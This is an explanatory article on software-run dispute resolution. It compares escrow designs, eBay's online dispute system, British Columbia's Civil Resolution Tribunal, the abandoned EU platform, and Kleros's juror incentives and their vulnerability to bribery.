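# Courts, arbitrators and escrow agents run by AI

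## What courts, arbitrators and escrow agents do, and what changes when software does it

AI dispute resolution uses software to settle disagreements that people would otherwise take to a judge, an arbitrator or an escrow agent. Trading platforms refunded buyers by fixed rules well before modern AI. Newer systems use language models (AI systems trained on text), which can read both sides' submissions and write a reasoned decision. Some of these systems only help a human decide, while others decide alone and release the money.

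Much of the attraction of using software is its lower cost. Federico Ast, in *Decentralized Justice in the NFT Metaverse*, describes a client who hires someone through an online platform, knows him only from a forum, and falls out with him over $500. Neither a court nor international arbitration is worth the trouble for that sum against an anonymous opponent. Ast heads Kleros, a service in which paid, randomly drawn strangers decide disputes, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but his point about cost is hard to dispute. What the client gives up in return is less obvious, and depends on how much a losing party can still check, contest or undo once software has done the work.

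### Three jobs

Settling a dispute involves three jobs: finding the facts, deciding who is right given those facts, and enforcing the decision. Suppose a buyer pays $1,000 for a website and says the work is defective. Finding the facts means checking whether the checkout page crashes. Deciding who is right means judging whether a crashing checkout page breaches the contract and, if so, whether the buyer should get a full or partial refund. Enforcing the decision means getting the money to whoever is owed it.

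In court, a judge, in some countries with a jury, hears the evidence and applies the law. If the loser doesn't pay, state officers can seize goods or take money from a bank account. Most losers pay because they know this can happen.

Arbitration is a private process in which the parties agree in advance to be bound by the decision of someone they appoint. The arbitrator finds the facts and issues a decision, called an award, but cannot enforce it. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to take the award to a court. Many countries base their law on enforcement on the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration (UNCITRAL, 2008), a template statute from the United Nations commission on trade law. Under Article 35, a court must enforce an award on written application, with few exceptions. The loser therefore complies partly because he agreed to the process and partly because a court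 can enforce the award.

Escrow is money that a third party, or a program, holds until the parties meet agreed conditions or someone decides their dispute. A traditional escrow agent decides very little beyond whether the conditions are met, and then pays out. Whether the loser is willing to obey hardly matters, because the money left their account before the dispute began.

Software makes it easy to split these jobs up and recombine them. Kleros' *ERC-792* is a standard for smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move funds by their own rules, without a bank or bailiff. Under the standard, one contract gives the ruling and another holds the money and carries the ruling out. The programmer of either contract doesn't need to know how the other works, so developers can swap one arbitration service for another. It also means that the contract holding the money will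 act the same way whether the ruling came from a retired judge, a crowd or a language model.

### The $1,000 website, in two kinds of escrow

The buyer wants to see the website before paying, but the seller wants the money before handing it over. Goldfeder, Bonneau and colleagues note in *Escrow protocols for cryptocurrencies* that online shops usually solve this with an intermediary, such as a credit card company, that can hold or reverse the payment. Bitcoin payments are irreversible, so strangers who pay in cryptocurrency need an explicit escrow. Goharshady (2021) argues in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* that nobody can trade physical goods securely on a blockchain without a trusted third party. A website is not a physical good, and a program can confirm that its files arrived, but somebody has to check whether they amount to the site that the buyer ordered.

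In the simplest arrangement, the buyer sends the $1,000 to the mediator, who passes it to the seller or returns it. The illicit marketplace Silk Road used a version of this. The mediator can keep the money, and two better designs are meant to prevent that.

The older one is a three-key escrow. Buyer, seller and arbiter each hold a cryptographic key, and any two keys together can release the money. If the buyer likes the website, buyer and seller sign and the arbiter isn't involved. If they disagree, the arbiter examines the evidence. *Contracts*, a guide for Bitcoin developers, gives an example involving damaged goods. With its proportions applied to a $1,000 payment, the buyer wants a full refund and the seller offers $100. The arbiter settles on a refund of $400, writes a transaction that pays $600 to the seller and $400 to the buyer, and signs it. Either party can then complete it by adding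 a signature.

A dishonest arbiter in this design cannot take the money alone, but he can collude with the seller, because their two keys together can send the $1,000 anywhere. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because a mediator who can award money over the loser's objection can also do so corruptly. The arbiter can also refuse to decide until somebody bribes him. If he has no money of his own at stake, he risks only his reputation by trying.

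Buyer and seller can move the money to a new three-key escrow with a different arbiter, but only if both sign. The party whom a crooked arbiter favours has no reason to sign, so *Contracts* is too optimistic in saying that this option means they need never worry about theft.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a better way to deter stalling, in which the arbiter deposits a bond equal to the payment, here $1,000. No one can withdraw the payment or the bond without a secret number that the buyer and seller share. In a dispute, they withhold the number until the arbiter has signed a decision. The bond doesn't deter bribery, because an arbiter who takes a bribe and rules promptly gets the bond back in full. To guard against bribery, Goldfeder and colleagues propose a group of mediators who decide by vote. Each side picks an equal number of mediators and the two sides jointly pick a tie-breaker,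 so a cheat has to win over a majority.

In the newer design, a pay-on-ruling contract, a smart contract holds the $1,000 and pays whomever the arbiter names. ERC-792's *Implementing an Arbitrable*, a programming tutorial, contains a small working example. The buyer deposits the price and names the seller and the arbiter. If the buyer raises no objection within a set period, the seller can withdraw the money. A buyer who objects must deposit the arbitration fee, say $50, and the seller must then match it before a deadline or lose by default. One fee pays the arbiter and the other is added to the $1,000, so the winner collects $1,050 and the loser has in effect paid for the arbitration. The tutorial's code can't split the money, so a buyer with a half-working website gets back either everything or nothing.

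A dishonest arbiter cannot pay himself here either, because the code allows only two recipients. But he can name the wrong one, and the contract then sends the money at once without a second signature. He can also lock the money up by submitting a refusal to arbitrate as his ruling. The contract then marks the dispute as resolved and pays nobody, and no function in the code can move the $1,050 after that. If he never answers, the money stays in the contract until he does. *The Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) recommends that an escrow contract pay only the buyer or the seller and also have a timeout. The tutorial's contract pays only those two but sets no time limit on the arbiter. Its programmers warn readers not to use it with real money.

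The three-key escrow gives the losing party little more protection than the tutorial's contract, because the arbiter needs only one other signature and the winner of a bad ruling will provide it. But if the buyer and seller both think the arbiter has failed them, the three-key escrow lets them overrule him together. The tutorial's contract doesn't allow this once the dispute has begun.

### Four degrees of automation

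The arbiter described so far could be a person. Software can take over that role to four degrees, and the website dispute would play out differently at each.

At the lowest degree of automation, software routes the case. It collects the buyer's complaint, sends it to the seller, counts the days and passes the file to a human arbiter. At the second, a model advises the arbiter. It might summarise three months of messages between buyer and seller and suggest a $400 refund, but the arbiter still reads the file and makes up her own mind. At the third, a model writes the whole decision, including the findings of fact, and the arbiter only reviews and signs it. At the highest, a model decides the case and its decision triggers the payment. In the Internet Court, for example, panels of models decide disputes and release escrowed money.

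Lawyers and engineers say there is a human in the loop when a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. A system in which a model drafts decisions and a person signs them formally meets that description. How much protection it gives depends on how thoroughly the signer reviews the draft, and a signature doesn't show whether the signer spent two minutes or two hours on the evidence.

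The effect of automation also depends on how the escrow is designed. A model that holds one of three keys still needs a party to sign before the money moves, whereas a model named as arbiter in a pay-on-ruling contract can move it alone. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) describes smart contracts with a function that pauses performance when a dispute starts, and others that let an arbitrator reverse a transaction on the ledger. But someone has to write those functions into the code before the dispute, and the website buyer is unlikely to have read that code.

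### What parties can check in a human

People who submit to a human judge or arbitrator have a set of checks, most so familiar that they go unnoticed. These checks amount to five questions.

- Who decided? Parties to an arbitration normally choose the arbitrator or agree on how to appoint one, and they know the name.
- Does the decision-maker have a conflict of interest? Under Article 12 of the Model Law an arbitrator must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about impartiality, and the duty lasts until the case ends. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, a party has fifteen days to challenge the arbitrator, and can go to court if the challenge fails.
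- What were the reasons? An arbitrator must sign a written award and state the reasons for it, unless the parties have agreed to do without them.
- Can anyone reverse the decision? The loser of a court case can usually appeal. The loser of an arbitration has much less to work with.
- What happens to the decision-maker who behaves badly? A judge can face discipline or removal. An arbitrator has fees and future appointments to lose, and a court can end the mandate of one who sits on a case without acting.

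That last power deserves a second look next to the tutorial's contract, where an arbiter who does nothing can hold the money indefinitely.

Each question can also be asked of an automated decision-maker, whether it is a refund rule or a panel of models. It is not clear what it would mean to sanction a model, or who should be named as having made the decision. Ast raises several of these questions about systems like his own in *Closing the Justice Gap in the Metaverse Age*, a set of slides hosted by UNCITRAL. He asks whether anonymous arbitrators are acceptable, whether arbitrators may have a financial interest in the dispute, and what judicial review could look like when a smart contract enforces the decision. The slides leave all three questions open.

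### Why awards are final

The answer on reversal is the weakest of the five even when the arbitrator is human. Under the Model Law, a party who dislikes an award can only ask a court to set it aside, normally within three months of receiving it. The court can do so if the arbitration agreement was invalid, if the party had no proper notice or no chance to present a case, if the arbitrator decided something that nobody submitted, or if the tribunal or its procedure departed from what the parties agreed. It can also set the award aside if the law does not allow arbitration of the subject or if the award conflicts with public policy. A mistake by the arbitrator is not a ground in itself, so if the arbitrator misreads the specification and concludes that a broken checkout page was never part of the deal, the buyer of the website is generally stuck with that decision. This finality is much of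 what the parties chose, because a full appeal would return them to the courts they had agreed to avoid, quite possibly in the other side's country.

The New York Convention, a treaty in force since 1959, extends that finality across borders. Under the Centre for International Law's text of the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), national courts must refer parties who have validly agreed to arbitrate to arbitration, and must enforce foreign awards without substantially heavier conditions than they place on domestic ones. They may refuse enforcement only on grounds that closely match those for setting an award aside, or because a competent court at the place of arbitration has already annulled or suspended the award. ICCA, a body of arbitration specialists, notes in its guide for judges that this list is exhaustive and that the party resisting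 enforcement bears the burden of proof. The register *Contracting States* lists 172 parties. UNCITRAL's status table (2026) shows Brazil, China, Germany and India as parties, but not Somalia or South Sudan.

These rules assume that the arbitrator decides, the loser declines to pay, and the winner asks a court for help. The loser can then object that he never received notice or that the arbitrator went beyond the agreement. With a pay-on-ruling contract, the winner doesn't need the court. Under the ERC-792 standard, any appeal the arbitrator contract offers has to come before the ruling reaches the contract that holds the money. After that, the seller has the $1,000. The buyer may still have a legal claim, but he has to bring it himself, and if he knows the seller only by a forum name, he may have nobody to sue.

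## eBay, PayPal and public online tribunals: automated settlement before language models

eBay's users have traded with strangers under user names since 1995, and the company had to deal with their quarrels almost from the start. In 1999 Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran a pilot project to resolve disputes between eBay buyers and sellers online. He recalls in Judiciary UK's *The Evolution of ODR* that about 200 cases arrived in two weeks, which seemed a huge number at the time. ODR stands for online dispute resolution, which means settling disputes through an online process, with or without a human decision-maker.

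The pilot grew into SquareTrade, a company whose mediators resolved several million eBay disputes over feedback, the public ratings that buyers and sellers give each other. But SquareTrade operated outside eBay's network and couldn't handle many other kinds of dispute. eBay bought the payment company PayPal in 2002, and in 2003 it brought dispute resolution in-house and hired Colin Rule to build the system. Rule has written or co-written most of the detailed accounts of it. He left in 2011 and later led Modria, which provided ODR to other organisations, so he had a commercial reason to present his earlier work favourably, though he is fairly open about its problems.

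### From complaint form to refund

*eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) describes the steps of a buyer's claim. eBay's money-back guarantee excluded services and websites for sale, so it would not have covered the $1,000 website. Suppose instead that a buyer pays $100 for a phone that arrives with a cracked screen.

The buyer has 30 days from delivery to complain. On the form, she chose between "not received" and "not as described", added details from further lists, and picked the outcome she wanted. The form had no box for describing the problem in her own words. *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) explains that an angry first message usually spoiled the exchange, so the software composed the buyer's first message from her selections and the seller was the first to write freely. This may well have produced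 more settlements, but a buyer whose problem fitted none of the options started at a disadvantage.

Buyer and seller then negotiated through eBay's messaging system. If they had not agreed after three business days, the buyer could pass the case to eBay's staff, who were to answer within 48 hours. A buyer who won got back the full price and the original postage. The guarantee never paid more than that, so a buyer whose phone battery set fire to her house would have had to claim for the damage elsewhere.

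By 2015 software was also making some of these final decisions. eBay confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015), by the trade news site ChannelX, and said the algorithms followed the same decision process as its staff. ChannelX saw little harm in software deciding whether a seller had provided tracking, but thought human judgment could be vital in less clear-cut cases.

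eBay used a separate, fully automated process for sellers' complaints about winning bidders who hadn't paid. The software notified the bidder, who had seven days to choose one of three replies: I have already paid, I want to pay now, or I don't want to pay. The two sides could then talk, or cancel the sale by agreement. But the seller could end the discussion at any point and give the bidder a "strike", and a bidder who collected too many strikes too quickly lost their account. The software counted the strikes but never judged who was right, leaving that decision to the seller.

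Bidders could appeal a strike. According to Rule, eBay automatically granted every first appeal, without telling bidders that it did so, and a person read only the second and later ones. First appeals made up 98% of all appeals. The policy was generous to bidders and saved a great deal of work, but in nearly all appeals nobody checked whether the strike was deserved.

### What the 60 million disputes were

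Writers on ODR often repeat that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year and that software closes 90% of them. The earliest source for both numbers appears to be *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), a set of slides from a talk in Washington while Rule still worked for eBay. The slides give "more than 60 million" disputes and "90% resolved entirely by software" without a definition or a breakdown. *Conflict (and Dispute Resolution) Is a Growth Industry* (Bruns, 2009), a blog post with notes on a talk by Katsh, gives a lower figure of some 40 million eBay disputes for the previous year.

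Later sources add little support for the figure. Rule gives 60 million again in his 2017 article and cites a 2015 BBC news story, although he had already used the number in 2010. Del Duca and colleagues also give 60 million, but they write that disputes were rising with the site's transactions, which grew by about 13% a year. At that rate, the total should have more than doubled between 2010 and 2017. The 60 million is best read as an internal company estimate from around 2010 that nobody outside eBay has audited.

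The 90% figure also covers many very small disputes. Del Duca and colleagues put the unpaid-item cases alone at "tens of millions" a year, so they must make up at least a third of the total. The seller in such a case has usually not shipped anything and wants back a fee of 1 or 2% of the price, perhaps $2 on a $100 sale. These cases explain much of the 90%. Rule's slides also list most cases as "resolved amicably", so many of the disputes that software closed must have ended because buyer and seller agreed. The 90% therefore measures how rarely eBay's staff had to step in, but not how often an algorithm ruled against someone or how often it was right.

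Rule (2013), in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, calls the caseload many times larger than that of the US court system, but his footnote counts only the 294,336 civil cases filed in federal district courts in a year. State courts hear far more civil cases than federal district courts do.

### Why the loser paid

A seller who lost the dispute over the cracked phone had little opportunity to defy the decision. The buyer had usually paid through PayPal, which eBay owned, and the company could reverse the payment.

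eBay also controlled the account. A seller who fell out with the company could lose his ratings, his place in search results and eventually his right to trade, and for someone who lived off eBay sales this mattered more than one refund. One corporate group found the facts, decided the case and enforced the decision.

The effect is close to that of a pay-on-ruling contract, except that a company such as eBay can choose to reverse its own mistakes.

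### A judge with customers on both sides

In his talks for eBay, Rule presented the company as a neutral host. *Online Dispute Resolution and the UDRP* (Rule, 2009), his slides for the World Intellectual Property Organization, stresses that eBay sells nothing, buys nothing and holds no inventory. By 2017 he was more critical, writing that he had arrived at eBay expecting it to be a credible mediator but learned that users rarely saw it as impartial, because it also set their fees, decided which listings to promote and suspended their accounts.

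In unpaid-item cases, eBay ran the tribunal and was also in effect the respondent, because its own money was at stake. It charged the seller a fee as soon as an auction closed, and a seller whose bidder didn't pay had to ask for the fee back. Sellers complained that the refund process was full of hidden deadlines, and hundreds of them turned up angry at eBay's 2004 conference in New Orleans.

When a buyer and a seller disagree, the platform's interest is less clear, because sellers pay the fees but would have no sales without buyers. Sellers have long suspected that eBay favours buyers. *Ebay Offers Buyers A New Dispute Resolution Process* (Stillman, 2009) described that year's changes as aimed at dissatisfied buyers, not abused merchants, and EcommerceBytes ran the headline "Sellers Say eBay Sides with Buyers in Damage Claims" in 2015. These are complaints from one side, and eBay's own research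 did not test them. Proving them would take a sample of decisions that outsiders could check against the evidence.

Rule's 2013 article describes that research. His team compared buyers' spending in the three months before and after a given month. Buyers who filed no dispute in that month spent 108% of their earlier amount, and those who filed one spent 114%. Buyers who reached an agreement with the seller increased their spending the most, to 117%, and even buyers who lost increased theirs more than those who had never complained. The exception was buyers whose cases took longer than six weeks, who made up under 1% of the accounts.

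Rule concludes that going through the process builds trust. That may be true, but nobody assigned buyers to disputes at random, and people who complain may already have been planning to buy more. Either way, if buyers who lose come back as long as the answer is quick, the platform has a much stronger commercial reason to be fast than to be right. The study didn't track what happened to sellers. Rule also mentions that eBay could raise its satisfaction scores by paying out more claims, though the effect wore off when the payments stopped.

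eBay did once hand a class of disputes to outsiders. Car sellers complained in 2005 that buyers were threatening them with bad ratings unless they threw in extras. eBay sent these cases to three independent organisations in rotation, so that the complainant couldn't pick the friendliest one, as complainants could in the international system for domain-name disputes. The filing fee was $130. That is reasonable when a bad rating can cost a car dealer over $1,000 in lost sales, but it would be absurd for a $100 phone, and this is roughly why the platform itself ended up judging the small cases.

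### British Columbia's public tribunal

Public bodies, including China's internet courts and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, have also moved disputes online. The Canadian tribunal, which opened in 2016, handles small claims up to C$5,000, condominium disputes, some car accident claims, and a few other areas. Its process is a lot like eBay's until the last two steps.

A person starts with the Solution Explorer, a free online questionnaire that gives legal information and template letters and leads to the right claim form. The parties then try to negotiate online. If that fails, a human case manager helps them look for an agreement. If they still can't agree, a tribunal member decides, usually on written submissions, and the winner can enforce the decision like a court order. Members have fixed salaries and terms of up to five years, and the tribunal publishes most final decisions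 with reasons.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts 35,146 uses of the questionnaire in the year to March 2025, a quarter of which led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved their problem on their own, though some presumably gave up. Of the 6,928 disputes it closed, 54% ended in agreement or withdrawal and 23% in a final decision by a member. Another 16% ended, in most cases, because the respondent never answered. Respondents can ask to cancel such a default decision, and members approved 73 of 83 requests, generally because the respondent had not received the notice. A bidder's first appeal on eBay also succeeded, but at the tribunal someone had first found out why the respondent did not answer.

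A party can also ask the British Columbia Supreme Court to review a decision. Parties made 33 such applications in the year, compared with 1,598 final decisions, and some succeed. In one case the court sent a condominium dispute back because the tribunal had not properly considered whether it needed to hear witnesses. In another, the Supreme Court agreed with the tribunal that an inflatable hot tub on a balcony was "patio furniture" under the building's bylaws, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The courts also decide which claims the tribunal may hear. Singh (2026) reports an August 2026 appeal ruling on this question in *CRT can hear passenger compensation claims against airlines*.

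The Civil Resolution Tribunal is slow and expensive by eBay's standards. The average dispute took 277 days, up from 150 two years earlier, and cost the tribunal C$2,109. Fees covered only about 4% of its spending, and the government decides its funding. A strike in the autumn of 2025 cut that October's closures by about 55%, according to *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025). The backlog has kept growing, from 8,044 open disputes in March 2025 to 9,874 at the end of the latest month reported, in 2026. The tribunal received 906 new disputes that month and closed 848.

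### Why the EU closed its platform

The European Union tried a third model, a platform that couldn't control the money as eBay did or issue orders as a tribunal could. This ODR platform opened to consumers in 2016, and online sellers had to link to it from their websites. When a consumer filed a complaint, the platform forwarded it to the trader. If the trader agreed, the platform passed the case to an approved dispute resolution body in a member state.

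Most traders didn't agree to take part. According to Regulation (EU) 2024/3228, which abolished the platform, two to three million people visited the site each year, but few filed a complaint, and traders agreed to proceed with only 2% of the complaints. That came to around 200 cases a year across the EU, which lawmakers thought too few to justify the running costs and the burden on sellers. The platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July.

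The software could collect and forward complaints well enough, but traders could ignore them without losing anything. On eBay, a seller who ignored the process could lose both the sale and the account.

### Refunds and account bans in 2025 and 2026

Platforms have disclosed little about whether language models now decide refunds and bans. eBay's 2015 statement referred to cases with "specific criteria", which sounds like fixed rules. A seller can learn a fixed rule, such as losing without a tracking number, and can point out when the software has misapplied it. A language model could read the messages and photographs in cases that used to need staff, but a seller who loses may be unable to tell which detail counted against him. Another model might also have decided differently, as happened with disputes from the crypto exchange Lemon.

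A user's right to appeal depends on where he lives and what the platform did. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a larger platform that suspends an account over illegal or prohibited content must give reasons and disclose any use of automated means. It must also offer an internal appeal that qualified staff supervise and software cannot decide alone. The user can then go to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. These rules don't cover a buyer who fails to get a refund for a cracked phone. She might invoke the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but it is doubtful that losing $100 would qualify.

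Users elsewhere depend more on the contract. *Informal dispute resolution initiated via eBay webform*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks platforms' terms, records that eBay's May 2026 terms send all disputes to arbitration unless the user opts out. Arbitration would give a banned seller a decision-maker from outside the company, but it is unlikely to be worth the effort for the buyer of a $100 phone, who will usually have to accept eBay's first decision.

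## Kleros: disputes decided by paid, randomly drawn strangers

eBay's users distrusted a judge that also charged their fees and could close their accounts. Kleros takes the platform out of the judging. Its smart contracts, originally on the Ethereum blockchain, draw the jurors from people who have deposited money and pay them according to how they vote. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, a critique from 2022, objected that nobody substantially vets these jurors and that the system relies on purely economic incentives. Both points are accurate, and the second is deliberate. Kleros's designers assume that jurors may be selfish and try to make the honest vote the profitable one.

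### The website dispute, step by step

*Kleros Short Paper v1.0.7* (Lesaege, Ast and George, 2019) explains the system with the example of a client in France who thinks a programmer in Guatemala has built her a poor site, a dispute much like the one over the $1,000 website. Suppose the buyer and seller of the $1,000 website had named Kleros as their arbiter, and that each juror earns a $15 fee and risks $20 worth of tokens per vote.

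Before any dispute arises, the escrow contract specifies which Kleros court would hear the case, how many jurors would decide it and which rulings they could choose from, such as refunding the buyer, paying the seller or giving the seller another week. Jurors can always refuse to arbitrate, but they can't invent a remedy, so they can order a $400 refund only if the contract lists it.

People who want to serve as jurors buy a token called PNK and stake it in a court that suits their skills. When the buyer files her complaint, the program draws tokens, and each drawn token gives its owner one vote. In the white paper's example, six people have staked 10,000 tokens between them and the program draws five tokens. One person owns two of the five and so has two votes. Drawing tokens favours the rich, but if every address had an equal chance instead, a cheat could create a thousand addresses for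 next to nothing and fill the jury.

Three jurors now receive the evidence and have three days to decide. Each one submits a hash, a cryptographic fingerprint of her vote mixed with a random number, and discloses the vote and the number after voting closes. Nobody can read the vote from the hash, and if she changes her vote later, it won't match the hash. A juror who never discloses her vote loses at least as much as one who voted for the losing side.

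If two of the three jurors vote for the buyer, she gets back the $45 jury fee that each party deposited at the start. The juror who voted for the seller loses $20. The other two jurors split that $20 and the seller's $45, receiving $32.50 each, and the smart contract returns the $1,000 to the buyer.

The seller can appeal. Each new panel has twice as many jurors as the last, plus one, so the panels grow from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and 31, and the jury fees rise from $45 to $105, $225 and $465. The last panel's ruling determines the pay of every juror in every round, so a juror who was in the majority on the first panel still loses her $20 if the last panel rules the other way.

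Outsiders can pay a party's appeal fees in the hope of winning the other side's extra stake. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, admit that this only partly helps people who can't afford to appeal. The jurors' fees come out of the funders' money, so funders will back both sides only when they disagree a good deal about who will win.

Some appeals also move the case from the specialised court to a more general one. Under the General Court's policy, jurors should uphold the earlier ruling if they lack the skills to judge the case and see no evidence of an attack such as bribery. If the first jurors misread the checkout code, the general panel may check only for evidence of an attack. The buyer is then not much better off than someone challenging an ordinary arbitral award, where a mistake is not a ground for challenge.

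### What a juror earns by matching the others

Kleros relies on what game theory calls a Schelling point, the answer people choose when they cannot communicate and each earns a reward for matching the others. Thomas Schelling's example was two strangers who have to meet in New York without arranging a time or place. Lesaege and his co-authors say the most common answer is noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

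With the fees and penalties above, a juror on a panel of three faces these payoffs if nobody appeals:

| How the other two vote | She votes for the buyer | She votes for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the buyer | +$15 | −$20 |
| One for each side | +$32.50 | +$32.50 |
| Both for the seller | −$20 | +$15 |

Suppose the checkout page crashes whenever anyone opens it. Each juror sees this, expects the other two to see it, and so expects to lose $20 by voting for the seller. If all three vote for the buyer, none of them can gain by switching alone, which makes honest voting a Nash equilibrium.

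But the table is symmetrical. If the jurors expect each other to side with the seller, for whatever reason, a vote for the buyer costs $20, so a unanimous wrong ruling is also an equilibrium. If the juror thinks each of the others will independently vote for the buyer with probability *q*, a vote for the buyer earns her 35 × (2*q* − 1) dollars more, on average, than a vote for the seller. She therefore expects to earn more by voting for the buyer whenever *q* is above one half. Her own opinion of the website affects her pay only by helping her guess what the others will think.

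Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, calls such wrong answers "phony focal points". The jurors might all open the home page, see that it looks fine, and assume that nobody else will bother to test the checkout. A shared prejudice against cheap freelancers would also lead them to agree on a wrong answer. Hochgürtel also retells the New York puzzle, but expects many people to choose Times Square at noon. Jurors may well disagree about an obvious breach of contract, since even two accounts of this textbook example differ on the obvious meeting place.

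Hochgürtel goes further and argues that many disputes, perhaps most, have no focal point, because the parties would have settled if the answer were obvious. This seems too strong, since people also end up in disputes when one side stalls or disappears. In the white paper's example, the programmer stops answering his email. Kleros probably handles cases like that well enough, but it is less clear that it handles close cases well.

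Sharma, a member of the Kleros cooperative, replies to the Cyberjustice Laboratory in *Kleros*. He says that written court policies give jurors common ground even in subjective cases, and that critics have produced no sound empirical evidence that Kleros juries reach unjust results. He may be right, but he doesn't offer a test showing that they match ordinary juries either. He agrees that an experiment comparing the two would be worth running.

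### A bribe that costs nothing if it succeeds

The worst known problem with this kind of voting is a bribery attack that predates Kleros. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, describes it in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credits it to Andrew Miller. Kleros adapted its voting from an earlier scheme of Buterin's. P is the normal reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra. The briber promises P plus epsilon to everyone who votes for the wrong answer, but pays only if that answer loses.

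Kleros also penalises jurors in the minority, so the bribe has to cover the penalty too. The website seller publishes a smart contract that promises $36 to any juror who votes for him and ends up on the losing side. That makes up for the $20 penalty and the $15 she would have earned by voting for the buyer, and leaves her $1 ahead. The payoffs become:

| How the other two vote | She votes for the buyer | She votes for the seller |
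|---|---|---|
| Both for the buyer | +$15 | +$16 |
| One for each side | +$32.50 | +$32.50 |
| Both for the seller | −$20 | +$15 |

The juror now never does worse by voting for the seller, and usually does better. She doesn't have to believe that the bribe will work, because the seller has taken over her risk. If all three jurors reason like this, they all vote for the seller, who collects $1,000 for a broken website and owes the jurors nothing because none of them is on the losing side.

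This briber needs enough money to make the promise credible, but pays nothing if enough jurors believe him, whereas an ordinary briber pays more for each juror who accepts.

### How well Kleros's defences hold up

Kleros's main safeguard is the right to appeal. If the buyer appeals and wins, each first-round juror who voted for the seller loses $20. If only one of the three jurors voted for the buyer, that juror receives all $45 in fees plus the $40 lost by the other two, for a total of $85. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect.

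Jurors who expect a reversal will therefore want more than $36. To be sure of beating the $85, the seller must promise each of the three jurors $106 and have $318 ready. The same guarantee takes $1,722 for a panel of seven, or $246 each, and $7,890 for a panel of fifteen, which is more than most people would tie up over a $1,000 website.

Still, the seller only has to hold this money, and he keeps it if the last panel rules for him. The buyer has to pay $105 for the first appeal and $225 for the second, or persuade a funder to pay. The cheap bribe succeeds if she gives up.

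Buterin had considered a similar defence, in which each round of voting decides who was right in the round before, but thought it fragile. If an attacker corrupts one late round by actually paying everybody in it, voters in all the earlier rounds have a reason to go along with him, because they expect the late round to determine their pay.

Lesaege and colleagues also cite Buterin's post for a second defence, in which jurors accept the bribe only with a certain probability, so that the truth would usually win while some jurors collected the briber's money. Their white paper doesn't mention that Buterin explains in the same post why this fails. If the bribe is large enough to make the wrong vote the better choice for an individual juror, she does best by taking it every time, and once every juror does so, the briber pays nothing. Buterin thought larger deposits were a simpler defence, though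 they only make the attack more expensive.

The white paper's third argument is that a corrupt ruling would wreck the value of PNK, so jurors who own the token would want a much larger bribe. This might hold for a scandal over millions of dollars, but it is hard to believe that anyone would sell their tokens because of a corrupt ruling in a dispute over a website.

Hiding votes does little to prevent this particular bribe, because the briber only needs to know how jurors voted after the ruling, when they have disclosed their votes. Jurors can also tell each other their votes beforehand. Sharma says that some discuss their cases in Telegram groups, and regards this as a strength. Such discussion would help if a juror who had found the crashing checkout page told the others, but the groups also give a briber a convenient place to advertise.

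Forking is the last resort against an attacker who has bought most of the tokens. Kleros would split into two copies, one that accepts the disputed ruling and one that rejects it. Honest users would move to the second, and the attacker's tokens would be worth little on the first. In 2021 this was a proposal with no formal mechanism. Lesaege and his co-authors wanted to let existing contracts move to the second copy if all parties agreed, but a seller who has just bought a ruling won't agree. The three-key escrow has the same weakness when the buyer wants to replace a crooked arbiter.

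Kleros may still work in practice. Buterin points out that Bitcoin-style mining has the same theoretical flaw and has survived, possibly because enough participants are honest. Kleros tested how users react to such a bribe in a pilot called Doges on Trial, but a pilot can't show what jurors would do when a briber has millions to gain.

### What Kleros has decided so far

Published counts of Kleros's disputes vary. Sharma reported 1,365 disputes and 779 jurors in late 2022. Kleros claimed more than 2,000 disputes when it announced the test version of its new software, which went live in November 2024. Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, a proposal for a rival system, says more than 1,000 since 2019. The figures don't conflict, because the first two are running totals for the whole system at different dates and Schuh's is a loose lower bound that was out of date by 2022.

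The totals are a poor guide to how often Kleros settles disputes like the one over the website, because much of its work consists of checking entries in public lists, such as whether a label on a blockchain address is correct. In its 2026 project update, Kleros counts 508 disputes in its Curation Court, 235 of them in 2025. It also lists fewer than 140 consumer and neighbourhood cases: nearly 120 from customers of Lemon, an Argentine crypto app, nearly 15 from the consumer protection office of the city of Junín, and three from a court pilot in Mendoza province. Kleros gives no figure for disputes over freelance work, although that is the example in its white paper.

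There is also very little evidence on whether the rulings were right. Kleros reports that its jurors came close to the traditional court's decision, but in only one test case, about a traffic accident in Mendoza. Sharma invited critics to look for flaws in the 1,365 disputes, but neither he nor Hochgürtel examines a contested ruling, so their argument is almost entirely about the design. To settle the question, an outside panel would have to reread the evidence in a sample of cases without knowing how the jurors had voted.

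The concentration of tokens is another open question. Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos (2026) report in *Decentralised Justice* that people with more money to stake often dominate the juror pools and that some treat voting as a way to earn a yield. They give no figures, but the effect of a large holding can be calculated. Someone who owns 30% of the tokens staked in a court has about a 22% chance of getting a majority on a panel of three. That chance falls to 13% on a panel of seven and 5% on a panel of fifteen, so appeals protect the parties from a large minority holder. For someone with 60% of the tokens, the chance rises with each appeal, from 65% to 71% and then 79%.

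The losing party can't easily find out whether this has happened. She sees the jurors' blockchain addresses, but three addresses may belong to one person, and that person may be the seller. The Model Law requires a human arbitrator to disclose conflicts of interest, but such a duty does little to protect her when nobody knows who the jurors are. Kleros has proposed courts that admit only people on a register of verified humans, with at most one vote each, but the seller could still be one of the jurors.

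### Whether courts will enforce a crowd's ruling

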